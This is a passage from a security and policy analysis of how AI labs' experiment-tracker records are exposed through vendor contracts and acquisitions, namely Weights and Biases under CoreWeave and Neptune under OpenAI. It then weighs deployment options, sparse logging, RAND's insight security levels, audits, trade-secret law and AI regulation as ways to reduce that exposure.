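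Customers accept the public terms by clicking a box or using the product. A separately signed contract took precedence over those terms, and the largest AI developers probably have one. Their contracts may forbid a transfer to a competitor or let them leave after a sale. The public terms are therefore good evidence about small developers but weak evidence about OpenAI or Meta.

### How the standard terms changed

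Weights and Biases' *Master Service Agreement* (2026), dated 29 June, gives the company much wider rights over customers' data than the 2023 version did.

| Subject | June 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use of customer data | Providing the software and service | Also improving products, developing new ones and improving AI features |
| Duration of that right | The subscription term | Continues after the contract ends |
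| Confidentiality | Customer data named as confidential | Not named, though the general definition probably covers it |
| Ownership | A clause confirms that the customer owns its data | No such clause |
| Deletion after the contract ends | Within 30 days of a written request | Under the company's own policies; on request, it starts deletion within 30 days |

Although the ownership clause is missing, the company still gets only a right to use a customer's data, not ownership of it. But the company now keeps that right after the subscription ends, so a lab that leaves should also ask for its data to be deleted. Even then, the company could keep any product improvements it had already made with the data.

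Weights and Biases must still keep customers' information confidential and use it only to perform its duties or exercise its rights under the contract. Because those rights include improving its products, an engineer could now study a customer's runs for that purpose without breaking the confidentiality clause. Passing one lab's config to another lab would still break it. The agreement doesn't expressly mention training AI models on customer data, but the right to improve AI features could cover that. For free and academic users, the company can also use the data for testing and development.

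The sale may not have caused these changes. The wider terms appeared between June 2023 and June 2026, and the company already had separate terms for AI features before CoreWeave bought it. But CoreWeave now decides what the next version will contain. The company can change the standard terms on its own, and a new version takes effect after 30 days or when the customer next uses the product, whichever comes first. A lab whose training jobs log around the clock would accept a new version almost immediately, probably before anyone there had read it. The June 2026 agreement also replaces earlier ones between the same parties, so it appears to cover runs that a customer logged years ago under the narrower terms.

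### Three versions in three months

The terms changed again on 4 August. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' terms, compared the old and new texts and found new rules on usage data, meaning information about how customers use the product and how well it performs. Previously the company could use this data only internally, and could share it only after anonymizing and aggregating it. It can now give identifiable usage data to its affiliates, subprocessors and service providers to provide and improve its products.

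The contract defines an affiliate as any company that controls Weights and Biases, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, so CoreWeave counts as one. Usage data probably doesn't include loss curves, but it could include how many runs a customer starts and how much data they send. CoreWeave could infer from a sudden rise in a lab's logging that a large training run has begun.

The August version also lists model weights, datasets and artifacts in its definition of customer data. The older definition already covered machine-learning models, so the change mostly clarifies the scope. Read literally, the company's right to use customer data to improve its products extends to weights that a customer uploads.

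A third change came with Weights and Biases' *W&B AI Terms* (2026), dated 30 September. The terms again allow the company to use customer data to develop and improve products, but subject to any settings the customer has chosen. According to the company's *Governance and security*, administrators of Enterprise and Pro accounts can control who uses the AI features and whether the company may use their data to improve performance. These customers can therefore refuse, if an administrator knows about the setting.

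The AI terms take priority over the customer's main contract, even one negotiated separately. A lab with a signed contract would have to check whether it lets the company add terms this way. According to ConductAtlas' automated summary of the main agreement's 30 September version, confidentiality now also covers information passing to or from either side's affiliates. If the summary is accurate, records that reach CoreWeave would have some contractual protection.

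### What a customer could recover after a breach

The company's duty to report breaches is narrower than its right to use data. Weights and Biases' *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) requires the company to notify customers "without undue delay" of a confirmed breach only if it affects personal data. Loss curves aren't personal data, but most run records include the name of the person who started the run, so a theft of whole records would probably qualify, while a theft of a dataset or checkpoint alone might not. The June agreement applied the addendum to customer data in general, but the August version limits it to personal data.

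The addendum also lets customers audit the company once a year, at their own expense and with 15 days' notice. But most will get an outside auditor's report instead, because they have to accept one if the auditor reviewed the same controls in the past 12 months and the company confirms that the controls haven't materially changed.

Weights and Biases limits its liability for a breach of confidentiality or security to three times the customer's fees over the previous 12 months. A lab that pays $200,000 a year could recover at most $600,000. The earlier estimate of the value of a 2.5-month lead on a $500 million training run was about $102 million, or 170 times as much. The limit doesn't apply to gross negligence, recklessness or intentional misconduct, so a customer could claim more if the owner deliberately misused the customer's records.

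Weights and Biases promises to carry at least $3 million a year in cyber insurance. Divided among its roughly 1,400 customers, that would be about $2,100 each. Its parent company, CoreWeave, is far richer, but the customer's contract is with Weights and Biases, LLC, and courts don't usually make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. A customer must also file any claim within a year of when it arises. The 2023 theft from OpenAI's forum became public more than a year after it happened, and a lab that discovered the loss of its records that late might have no claim left.

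### What CoreWeave could gain from the records

CoreWeave rents computers to AI developers, many of which compete with each other. According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, OpenAI signed three contracts with it in 2025, worth $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion, and Meta signed one worth $14.2 billion that runs to 2031. Microsoft accounted for over 60% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Readit's *CoreWeave Signs Multi-Year Anthropic Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed in April 2026, after Meta expanded its deal by $21 billion. It also reports that nine of the ten leading AI model providers are now CoreWeave customers.

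Two companies with an interest in those records have also owned CoreWeave shares. Nvidia, which supplies CoreWeave's chips and trains its own models, already had a stake when CoreWeave went public in March 2025. It is also a customer of the tracker, according to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave acquisition of Weights and Biases*. OpenAI received $350 million of stock under its first contract with CoreWeave. A minority stake doesn't entitle either company to read a subsidiary's files, but it gives CoreWeave another reason to keep them happy.

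A training recipe would be worth less to CoreWeave than to OpenAI, because CoreWeave mainly rents out computers and doesn't sell a leading model of its own. CoreWeave could profit more from the machine readings. Suppose a lab rents 8,000 GPUs from a rival cloud at $2.50 an hour, or about $175 million a year, and the readings show that they are busy 60% of the time. If CoreWeave's own systems reach 75%, the lab could do the same work with a fifth fewer chips and save $35 million a year. A salesperson with this information would know how much CoreWeave could charge and still win the contract.

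This use of customer data seems to fall outside the contract, which covers the company's products and not CoreWeave's sales. But the lab would have trouble telling whether a salesperson had seen its data or had just guessed well. CoreWeave said in its announcement that the purchase "provides actionable insight into AI's highest-impact uses across the industry". That may mean only that CoreWeave would learn what kinds of applications its new customers were building.

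CoreWeave also has a strong reason to leave the records alone. Its 2025 contracts with OpenAI and Meta were worth $36.6 billion, and even the higher reported price of Weights and Biases was less than 5% of that. If Meta discovered that its tracker records had helped OpenAI, or the other way round, CoreWeave could lose far more than the information was worth. This risk should restrain its managers, but it does less to restrain an employee with a private motive and nothing to restrain an intruder.

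### ARIA reads what researchers used to read

ARIA, the agent that CoreWeave launched in June 2026, can go through thousands of runs and tens of thousands of metrics in minutes, according to Riley. When a researcher opens a project, it reads the runs, works out how the project is organised, and builds charts and reports that the whole team can see, such as a heat map of a sweep. It can also look across projects and into teammates' experiments.

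Weights and Biases' *CoreWeave ARIA* adds that the agent analyses records of AI applications in use and can run the research cycle itself. A researcher describes what they want to learn, and ARIA forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, launches the runs, compares the results with a baseline and recommends what to try next.

A thief with a stolen account could use the same abilities. Someone who has copied 18,970 runs still has to find the few that matter, and internal names such as "kestrel-4" make that slower. With ARIA, they could ask which changes lowered the loss most and get a chart. The agent might also connect a code name with a note that explains it. Nothing suggests that ARIA gives one customer access to another's records, so it would increase the damage from a hijacked account without exposing other labs.

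It isn't clear which company's AI model reads the data that ARIA analyses. Weights and Biases (2025) listed the technology behind its AI features in February of that year, before the sale. The list included one company, OpenAI, and five smaller models, such as Llama Guard, which developers can run on their own machines. CoreWeave may have chosen a different provider for ARIA. It also rents out access to open models that it runs itself, so it could operate the agent without sending anything to an outside company.

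If ARIA does use an OpenAI model, a competitor of OpenAI would send parts of its run records to OpenAI whenever one of its researchers asked the agent a question. The provider's terms would then govern those records, and Weights and Biases accepts no responsibility for what the provider does. A lab should get the provider's name and data storage rules before turning the agent on.

### Forge brings more of a lab's work to one company

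CoreWeave (2026) now presents the tracker as part of Forge, alongside services for fine-tuning models, running them for users, and testing agents in sandboxes. Forge's registry is the master list of a customer's models, agents and datasets. Another service runs a customer's own weights on chips the customer chooses. A lab that used all of Forge and also rented its training computers from CoreWeave would have its experiments, weights, agent code and hardware with one supplier.

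Forge and CoreWeave's infrastructure have separate login pages, so an intruder who gets into one doesn't automatically get into the other. But customers of the shared tracker have signed in through CoreWeave since September, so a flaw in that sign-in system could expose their tracker records and anything else they keep in Forge.

Other outside companies already handled the tracker's data before CoreWeave bought it. An undated list from before the sale, published by Weights and Biases, names 12 suppliers, including the cloud divisions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Datadog for monitoring, FullStory for recording users' sessions, and OpenAI for running evaluations. A FullStory recording of a researcher using the product might show the charts on their screen, depending on the recording settings.

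The rules for personal data make it easy for Weights and Biases to add CoreWeave staff and systems, because customers agree in advance that it may use any affiliate to process that data. When it adds other suppliers, the company updates a web page, and customers can subscribe to email notices. A customer can raise reasonable objections, but if the two sides can't agree, its only remedy is to end the contract.

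### When a competitor buys the tracker

OpenAI announced the Neptune agreement on 3 December 2025. In *We are joining OpenAI*, Neptune's founder, Niedźwiedź (2025), quoted the OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor as saying that OpenAI's research "converts compute into understanding" and that metrics are where the two meet.

OpenAI bought Neptune, which had 60 staff, for an undisclosed price. Neptune described itself as a platform that leading AI labs used, though its publicly known customers don't include OpenAI's closest rivals. Any competitor that did keep its records there would have had more to fear than a customer of CoreWeave's tracker, because OpenAI trains the same kind of model and could use a training recipe immediately.

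Neptune said in its customer FAQ that it would not transfer "customer content or PII" (personally identifiable information) to OpenAI. This promise covers the run records, but it doesn't mention data about how customers used the service, such as the size and timing of their runs. It also can't cover what Neptune's staff remembered. An engineer who had helped a lab display the metrics of its largest run would know something about that run and might soon be working for OpenAI. The engineer would probably still have a legal duty to keep it secret, but the lab couldn't easily check whether they did.

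The agreement was subject to conditions, so OpenAI didn't own Neptune on the day of the announcement. If the purchase closed before the hosted service shut down on 5 March 2026, OpenAI would have owned a company whose servers still held other developers' records. Between the closing and the shutdown, the customers' main protection would have been Neptune's promise and its internal controls.

### Ninety-two days to leave

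Neptune stopped accepting new customers and cancelled automatic renewals as soon as it announced the deal. It promised refunds for unused time and limited further work on the product to stability and security fixes. Hosted customers had 92 days to copy their records with Neptune Exporter. The company planned to turn off the service at 10 a.m. Pacific time on 5 March and begin irreversibly deleting any remaining data. Customers could ask for earlier deletion.

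Copying the records may have been slower than their size suggests. By the earlier estimate, 18,970 runs take up about 3 TB, which a one-gigabit connection can move in less than seven hours. But on 9 and 15 January Neptune published advice on speeding up exports, so the service was probably the bottleneck for some customers. It didn't add instructions for exporting the model registry, the customer's catalogue of finished models, until 11 February, which left 22 days for any team that had been waiting for them.

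Customers who ran Neptune on their own machines never had their records on Neptune's servers, so the sale gave OpenAI no access to those records. But Neptune planned to delete its software packages on 8 March, after which a customer that hadn't saved a copy would be unable to reinstall the program if it failed. Any customer that kept using the tracker would also get no fixes unless it had negotiated support.

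Customers who left Neptune copied their records to their own storage and then, in many cases, to another vendor. Each copy has to be protected, and a hurried team may forget to delete the intermediate one in its own storage. Comet and Lightning AI, two of the vendors that Neptune suggested, have since disclosed intrusions. A customer that moved to Weights and Biases would have left Neptune, which OpenAI was buying, for a tracker whose owner has OpenAI as one of its biggest customers.

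It is hard to verify from outside that Neptune deleted its customers' data as promised, and the FAQ doesn't mention backups. If Neptune did delete everything, the closure was good for secrecy, because Neptune no longer has any data to leak. Weights and Biases still holds years of its customers' old runs.

Weights and Biases could give its customers as little as a third of the warning that Neptune gave. Since August, according to ConductAtlas, it may end a standard contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, refunding the unused part of the fee. Customers are solely responsible for copying their data out beforehand. CoreWeave shows no sign of planning to close a product it has just put at the centre of Forge, but a lab on standard terms should plan for 30 days' notice.

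A customer can also lose access while the service stays open. Weights and Biases used a website banner to tell visitors in some places that they could no longer use its services there from 1 September 2025, "to comply with applicable regulations". The banner included an email address for people who needed help retrieving their data.

### How customers reacted to Scale AI and Hugging Face

Scale AI pays people to write and label training data for AI developers, so it has to know what a customer is trying to teach its models. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days, news outlets reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, was preparing to leave. OpenAI confirmed that it was also phasing out its work with Scale, although it had begun doing so before the deal.

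The reaction shows that leading developers take a competitor's ownership seriously even when the competitor buys less than half of a supplier. They could also act fairly easily, since a lab orders labelled data in batches and can give the next batch to another supplier. Leaving a tracker takes much more work, because it holds years of past results and every training program contains code that sends data to it. Neptune's customers could not choose whether to stay, because the sale ended the service for all of them.

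Nvidia, which trains its own models, bought Hugging Face in 2026 and now owns a site where other developers keep private models. Meta similarly bought into a supplier that served its rivals, but most of those developers also need Nvidia's chips, which makes their position more awkward. A lab that moved its files elsewhere would still depend on Nvidia for hardware, so it would have good reason to leave quietly. A small number of public complaints would therefore be weak evidence that customers trust the new owner.

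Some AI developers evidently stayed with Weights and Biases, which still listed Perplexity and others as customers more than a year after the sale. That list calls for some caution, because the June 2026 terms let the company use a customer's name and logo in its marketing without asking each time. Still, the difference from Scale makes sense, because CoreWeave already supplied many of the same labs and didn't compete with them in selling models.

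### Does a large owner make the records safer?

A small vendor struggles to pay for good security. Having one person monitor security at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. At a company of Neptune's size, that would be about 7% of the staff, before assigning anyone to fix flaws or review code. CoreWeave can spread this cost over a much bigger business. Its largest customers can also demand strong controls, and some of the improvements they pay for may reach the tracker.

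A large owner might also reduce the number of outside companies involved. If CoreWeave moved the shared service from Google's cloud to its own data centres, it would no longer need to trust Google with the records. The move would be risky because engineers would have to copy every customer's data. CoreWeave would also have to protect the data at least as well as Google does.

The main argument that an acquisition could weaken security is that it connects the two companies' systems. The Railway intruder got so far because an internal system trusted a minor credential. When one company absorbs another, its engineers create many such links, since the purchase is meant to let the products work together. They may also inherit old accounts and settings that nobody fully understands. A richer company with more valuable customers is also a more attractive target, so some of the extra security spending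 only keeps up with stronger attackers.

In the ten-lab example, the vendor had a 2% chance per year of an intrusion that exposed every lab's records. If a new owner's money and staff cut this to 1.5%, the labs are better off as long as the new connections to the owner's other systems add less than 0.5 points. If the connections add exactly 0.5 points, the total stays at 2%, but the labs are worse off because some intrusions would now start in those other systems and could take model weights along with the run records.

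The owner's improvements and the new connections also tend to come at different times. Engineers can join two login systems in months, while a security team may need years to clean up the software it has inherited. The tracker moved to CoreWeave's sign-in system about 17 months after the purchase, but outsiders can't tell whether the work needed to make the connection safe was finished by then.

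## How can a lab reduce what it stands to lose?

A lab can limit its losses by choosing where its tracker runs, which determines who outside the lab can reach the records, and by logging less, which leaves less for an intruder to find. Both make researchers' work slower and less convenient, and laws and audits put only weak pressure on labs to do either.

### Four places to keep the records

Besides the three deployments that vendors sell, a lab can build its own tracker, as OpenAI plans to do with Neptune's tools. The table compares these four options. Its division of work for the vendor's deployments comes from Weights and Biases' *Deployment options overview*, and its staffing figures are rough estimates.

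| | Multi-tenant | Dedicated | Self-managed | In-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data | The lab and the vendor's support staff | The lab and the vendor's support staff | The lab | The lab |
| Who patches the software | Vendor | Vendor | Lab, with the vendor's fixes | Lab, with its own fixes |
| What one breach exposes | Possibly every customer | One lab, unless the intruder controls the vendor's accounts | One lab | One lab |
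| What still reaches the vendor | Everything logged, except files in the lab's own storage | Everything logged, except files in the lab's own storage | Support messages, and crash reports unless the lab turns them off | Nothing |
| Staff | Almost none | A few hours a month | Part of an engineer's time | Several engineers |
| Lost features | None | Some arrive later | Some arrive later or not at all | All the vendor's future work |

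If the lab rents its servers, its cloud provider also has some access in the self-managed and in-house cases.

Weights and Biases manages single sign-on through Auth0 on its shared system, but a lab with a dedicated copy of the tracker can run sign-on itself, so a breach at Auth0 wouldn't open that copy. The vendor and the lab share responsibility for the application's security, so the lab needs someone who knows which tasks are its own.

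A lab that manages its own tracker stops the vendor's staff from reading its data, but it has to patch the software itself. When Weights and Biases finds a flaw, it can fix its hosted systems at once, whereas a self-managing lab has to notice, test and install the new release, and attackers can study that release in the meantime. The delay matters much less if the lab keeps the tracker on a private network, which many teams that run their own tools have failed to do.

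Labs that manage the tracker themselves still run the vendor's logging library inside their training programs. The library reports its own fatal errors to the vendor unless the lab changes a setting.

A lab can remove the vendor completely by building its own tracker, but this is expensive. Four engineers at $500,000 each would cost $2 million a year, ten times the $200,000 subscription in the earlier example. A leading developer could easily afford this, since it is 0.4% of the cost of a $500 million training run, but a company with 30 researchers probably couldn't. The lab would also be the only organisation looking for flaws in the software.

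### Storage that the lab owns

Weights and Biases lets customers keep files in their own cloud storage, a feature it calls "bring your own bucket". Even on the shared system, each team can have its own bucket. According to Weights and Biases' *Bring your own bucket (BYOB)*, these files are then stored separately from the rest of the record.

| Stays in the vendor's database | Goes to the lab's bucket |
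|---|---|
| Details of users, teams, projects, experiments and artifacts | Artifact files, such as datasets and checkpoints |
| Reports | Experiment files and metrics |
| Experiment logs and machine readings | Images and other media |
| Printed output | Exported run history |

The vendor therefore keeps the printed output and the reports, in which researchers explain what worked. The config is on neither list, but it probably stays in the database with the other details of the experiment. The feature protects weights and datasets more than the recipe. Weights and Biases warns that it also doesn't cover Weave, so traces from AI agents stay with the vendor.

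The lab still has to let Weights and Biases' account read, write and delete files in its bucket, because the service needs the files to draw charts. On Amazon, the lab also creates an encryption key and lets that account use it. The lab can withdraw these permissions within minutes of hearing about a breach, but this doesn't recover files an intruder has already copied.

These permissions also link customers to one another. Under the setup instructions for Amazon buckets, all multi-tenant customers trust the same Weights and Biases role, and all dedicated customers trust the same Weights and Biases account. An intruder who controlled that account might reach the buckets of many labs that had paid for separate copies, unless Weights and Biases limits each part of its system to one customer. The instructions for CoreWeave's storage add a condition that ties access to the customer's own organisation.

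CoreWeave's storage has a different drawback. Weights and Biases invites customers to put their bucket there (*Bring your own bucket with CoreWeave AI Object Storage*), but CoreWeave owns Weights and Biases, so a lab that accepts moves its files from the vendor's servers to its owner's.

A browser or training job opens a file in the bucket through a temporary link that works without a login, so anyone who copies the link can use it until it expires. Weights and Biases recommends that the bucket accept these links only from the customer's own networks, so researchers at home have to connect through the company network first.

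It is less clear whether a lab can hold its own encryption key for a dedicated copy. Weights and Biases lists customer-managed keys among the features available with Enterprise support, but says in its encryption documentation that it controls the database and storage keys for every dedicated copy. It uses the cloud providers' "customer-managed key" feature, but the customer is Weights and Biases, not the lab. A lab that wants to hold the key should get a written answer from the company before signing a contract.

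### Logging less

Some controls work wherever the tracker runs, because they limit what the training program sends.

A lab can store less in the tracker by turning off automatic capture. Weights and Biases' library has settings that stop it from collecting printed output, code, Git details and machine readings, and a lab can set them once in the training library that all its researchers use. Without these records, an engineer whose job crashed overnight has to find the error message on the training machine, and two researchers with different results can't check in the tracker whether they ran the same code.

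**Delayed upload.** The tracker's library can also save logs on the training machine without sending anything, so the lab can remove sensitive fields before uploading the rest. But nobody can watch the run live unless the lab has another way to display the loss curve. If a run on 512 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour goes wrong at the start of a ten-hour night and nobody notices until morning, the lab wastes $12,800.

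A lab can keep its settings files in its own repository and log only an identifier for each one in the tracker. Researchers then need a second login to read the settings, and the link breaks if somebody moves the file. The identifier should be random, because a checksum of a short file lets someone who guesses the contents confirm the guess. If a file has five unknown settings with ten plausible values each, it has only 100,000 possible versions, and a laptop can compute that many checksums in about a second.

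**A lab can use code names** such as "Kestrel-4" instead of descriptive names such as "sparse-attention-4", which reveal most of the idea. The lab also has to protect the list that links names to techniques, and researchers have to keep explanations out of their notes. New employees will struggle to read old results, and a search for "attention" will miss the relevant runs.

### One run, logged two ways

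Suppose a lab tests a new optimiser on a model with 6.4 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens with 512 GPUs for 70 hours. The table shows two invented records of this run.

| Part of the record | Logged fully | Logged sparingly |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 32 layers, width 4,096 | Random identifier for a private file |
| Optimiser | Its rule and five settings | "kestrel-4" |
| Data | 60% web text, 25% code, 15% mathematics | "blend-17" |
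| Loss | Every one of 238,000 steps, ending at 2.05 | 100 points, ending 0.06 below the old optimiser |
| Machine readings | 512 GPUs for 70 hours | Off |
| Printed output and code changes | 40 MB of text, 212 changed lines | Off |
| Checkpoint | 26 GB file | Random identifier |
| Note | "Beats the old optimiser at all three sizes" | "See document 114" |

With the full record, an intruder could repeat the experiment immediately. They could also calculate the run's compute as 6 × 6.4 billion × 1 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²² operations. Dividing that by 35,840 chip-hours gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each GPU, which would show how efficiently the lab uses its hardware. The changed lines might contain the optimiser, and the checkpoint would give the intruder a working model.

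The intruder would learn from the sparse record that something called kestrel-4 lowered the loss by 0.06 and that the run lasted 70 hours. To use the idea, they would have to find out what kestrel-4 is from the lab's code or staff. But the record also includes the name of the researcher who started the run, so a spy would know whom to approach. The lab could start runs from a shared service account, but then colleagues wouldn't know whom to ask about a result.

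Subtracting the same baseline from every run can still reveal how loss falls with compute. If the lab had subtracted 3.00 from each loss in the earlier scaling-law example, the results would read 0, −0.40 and −0.68. The drops between them are still 0.40 and 0.28, so an intruder who knew that each run used ten times the compute of the one before could still work out the exponent of 0.155 and predict a next drop of 0.20. Running times of 7, 70 and 700 hours on the same machines would strongly suggest that tenfold increase. Comparing each run with the old recipe at the same size, as in the table, avoids this problem because the record then shows only the gain from the new recipe.

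A lab that leaves information out of its hosted tracker still needs that information, so it also has to keep a full private record. A lab that wanted to log every run this sparingly would do better to run its own tracker. Sparse logging makes more sense for the few projects that a rival would most want to copy.

### Limiting what a stolen account can reach

Restricting each team to its own project reduces the damage from a stolen password. If 200 researchers work in ten teams of equal size, a stolen account then exposes a tenth of the records on average. The drawback is that teams repeat each other's experiments, which OpenAI's robotics team adopted a tracker partly to avoid.

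Each team with sensitive data needs its own storage bucket. In Weights and Biases' example, a team called Omega has its own bucket while a team called Kappa uses the organisation's default one. Omega's members can open Kappa's files, but not vice versa.

Short-lived keys limit how long a leaked key stays useful. If a key expires after 12 hours, a thief who finds it in months-old code can't use it. Training jobs that run for weeks need a system that renews these keys automatically, and engineers have to maintain it. If renewal fails, the tracker stops updating, although Weights and Biases' library keeps a local copy of the run.

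Export alerts tell the security team when an account downloads far more than usual. If the alert threshold is 200 runs a day, copying 18,970 runs without triggering an alert takes 95 days, which gives the lab more time to notice the copying some other way. Researchers who compare many old runs will cause false alarms. Agents such as ARIA would trigger the alerts constantly and need separate limits.

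Deleting runs on a schedule reduces the number of records a thief could take more than it reduces their value. If a lab logs 5,000 runs a year and deletes each after a year, a thief in the fourth year finds about 5,000 runs instead of up to 20,000, but these are the newest and probably the most useful. Researchers also lose old negative results and may repeat failed experiments. Deletion isn't immediate. Weights and Biases updates its index of the data first and clears the storage later, without guaranteeing when. If a lab sets its own storage bucket to delete old files automatically, it may lose the history of runs it meant to keep.

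### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs). Each is meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number, from amateurs to major states, and includes the measures of the lower levels. They describe the protection needed against each class of attacker and leave each lab to decide which insights deserve it. They don't discuss trackers, so the last column of the table below is an inference.

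| Level | Main measures added for insights | Consequence for a tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software that detects intrusions on important machines | Any well-run hosted service could fit |
| 2 | Access by role, sharing only with teams that need the information, formal exit procedures | Separate projects, with prompt removal of people who leave |
| 3 | Compartments with code names, monitoring of data flows, short-lived administrator access, pinned software versions | A dedicated or self-managed copy, with a logging library the lab has checked |
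| 4 | Networks with no internet connection for the most sensitive work, separate encryption keys for each compartment | A tracker inside each isolated network |
| 5 | Staff confined to one compartment, no remote work, different suppliers for different compartments | A different tracker for each compartment, with no digital link between them |

A compartment is a group of insights that only named people may see. At level 3, the lab keeps a list of those people for each compartment, has them sign separate confidentiality agreements, and enforces the list through its login system. It also logs every transfer between compartments and looks for unusual patterns, such as repeated copying from several compartments to one place. A lab using a multi-tenant tracker could do some of this with project permissions, but would depend on the vendor for the logs.

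At Level 4, a lab can't use hosted trackers for its most sensitive work, because it runs that work on "air-gapped" networks, which have no physical connection to the public internet. A training job there can't send its loss curve to a vendor, whether the vendor runs a shared system or a dedicated copy in its cloud. A self-managed tracker would also fall short if several sensitive compartments used it, since labs at this level minimise or remove shared databases. They also ban AI coding assistants that send data to outside companies, which would exclude any tracker agent that relies on an outside model. The lab could still use a hosted tracker for less sensitive projects.

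Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional data researcher, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the training team's leader sends her a summary instead. At level 3, a researcher cleared for the recipe prepares the summary, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged data. At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people supervise the delivery of the summary on a storage device.

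In a tracker with open projects, she could have found the answer herself in a few minutes by filtering a chart.

### Does separation slow research too much?

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about security measures that reduce productivity and collaboration. Most accepted both that security was needed and that these measures greatly hinder work, but they differed on whether the protection was worth the disruption for a particular company.

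The earlier estimates allow a rough comparison of the costs and benefits of compartments. If compartments slow a lab's research by 5%, the lab falls 0.6 months behind over a year. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, it would have to spend about $27 million more to get the same result from a $500 million run. If the compartments also cut the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 1%, and a theft would give a rival a 2.5-month lead worth $102 million, the expected benefit is 4% of $102 million, or about $4 million. On these numbers, compartments pay off only if they slow research by less than about 0.75%.

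This favours the objection, but it counts only one rival and assumes that the lab loses exactly what the rival gains. It also leaves out the harm to everyone else if a thief uses the insight to build something dangerous. So a government could reasonably want more protection than a lab would pay for, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some measures at levels 4 and 5 to need government help anyway.

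The objection is much weaker at levels 1 and 2, which the RAND researchers consider ordinary good practice that adds little burden. They compare level 3 to what defence contractors and other regulated companies already do. Secure buildings and staff vetting for the higher levels can take years to put in place, so a lab that may need them later has to start early.

### What an audit can tell a customer

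Weights and Biases passes SOC 2 audits, which use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, but the vendor chooses whether to include confidentiality, availability, processing integrity and privacy. The vendor also describes the system being audited and designs the controls that the auditor tests. A clean report therefore means that the vendor's chosen controls worked during the audit period, but the audit doesn't require them to be strong enough to stop a state's hackers.

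A lab can check the vendor's audit report for any suppliers the audit left out, such as the database host or the login service, and might need separate reports for them. The report also lists controls that the vendor expects customers to operate themselves, such as removing former employees' access.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose deeper audits of leading AI developers, with access to confidential information and four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and judge the top two not yet feasible. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend new reviews after major changes. If a lab's audit covered its tracker, the move to CoreWeave's sign-in system would be an obvious reason for a new review. But their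 examples of information security risk are theft of a model or user data, so an auditor could follow the proposal and still give little attention to run records.

Better technology could reduce the need to trust the vendor. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data while a program is using it. In principle, it could let a hosted tracker draw charts without exposing the records to the vendor's staff. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked the most important work in AI security, placing confidential computing fourth and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI labs and could profit from the recommendation on audits, as the paper discloses.

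### What trade-secret law requires

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The EU's trade secrets directive has a similar test. Courts consider steps such as confidentiality agreements, access limits and labels, and don't expect perfect security. The separate projects and code names described above would help a lab show that it took reasonable measures, while leaving its tracker open to the internet would weaken its case.

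Storing records with a vendor doesn't normally end trade secret protection, provided the vendor has a duty to keep them confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people with no such duty. Failed experiments can also be trade secrets. The official comments on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US states' trade secret laws, give the example of costly research proving that a process won't work.

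The law offers limited protection. A lab can sue after a theft if it finds out and can identify the thief, but a judgment means little to a foreign intelligence agency. The law also doesn't stop a competitor from using an idea it discovered independently, and a competitor with a stolen config could claim it did so.

### Rules for AI developers protect weights first

The laws written for advanced AI concentrate on model weights. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A nonbinding explanatory note in the Act also suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets".

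The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to guard against outside attackers and insiders, but its most specific measures apply to the parameters of unreleased models. For example, signatories must keep a register of every place that stores those parameters. General measures, such as stronger logins, would also protect a tracker on the lab's own network but would do less for records on a vendor's servers.

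California's SB 53 applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a compute threshold. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights, and they must report a theft of weights if it results in death or injury. The law doesn't require them to report a stolen training recipe, and it places no duties on a tracker vendor that doesn't train such models.

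The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tied security levels to preventing the theft of model weights. Either company may protect its algorithmic secrets just as carefully, but these documents didn't commit it to do so.

Some protections for weights also don't work for records. In May 2025 Anthropic described limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to copy. The metrics from a medium-sized run would take about two minutes, and a lab that uses a hosted tracker deliberately sends them out anyway.
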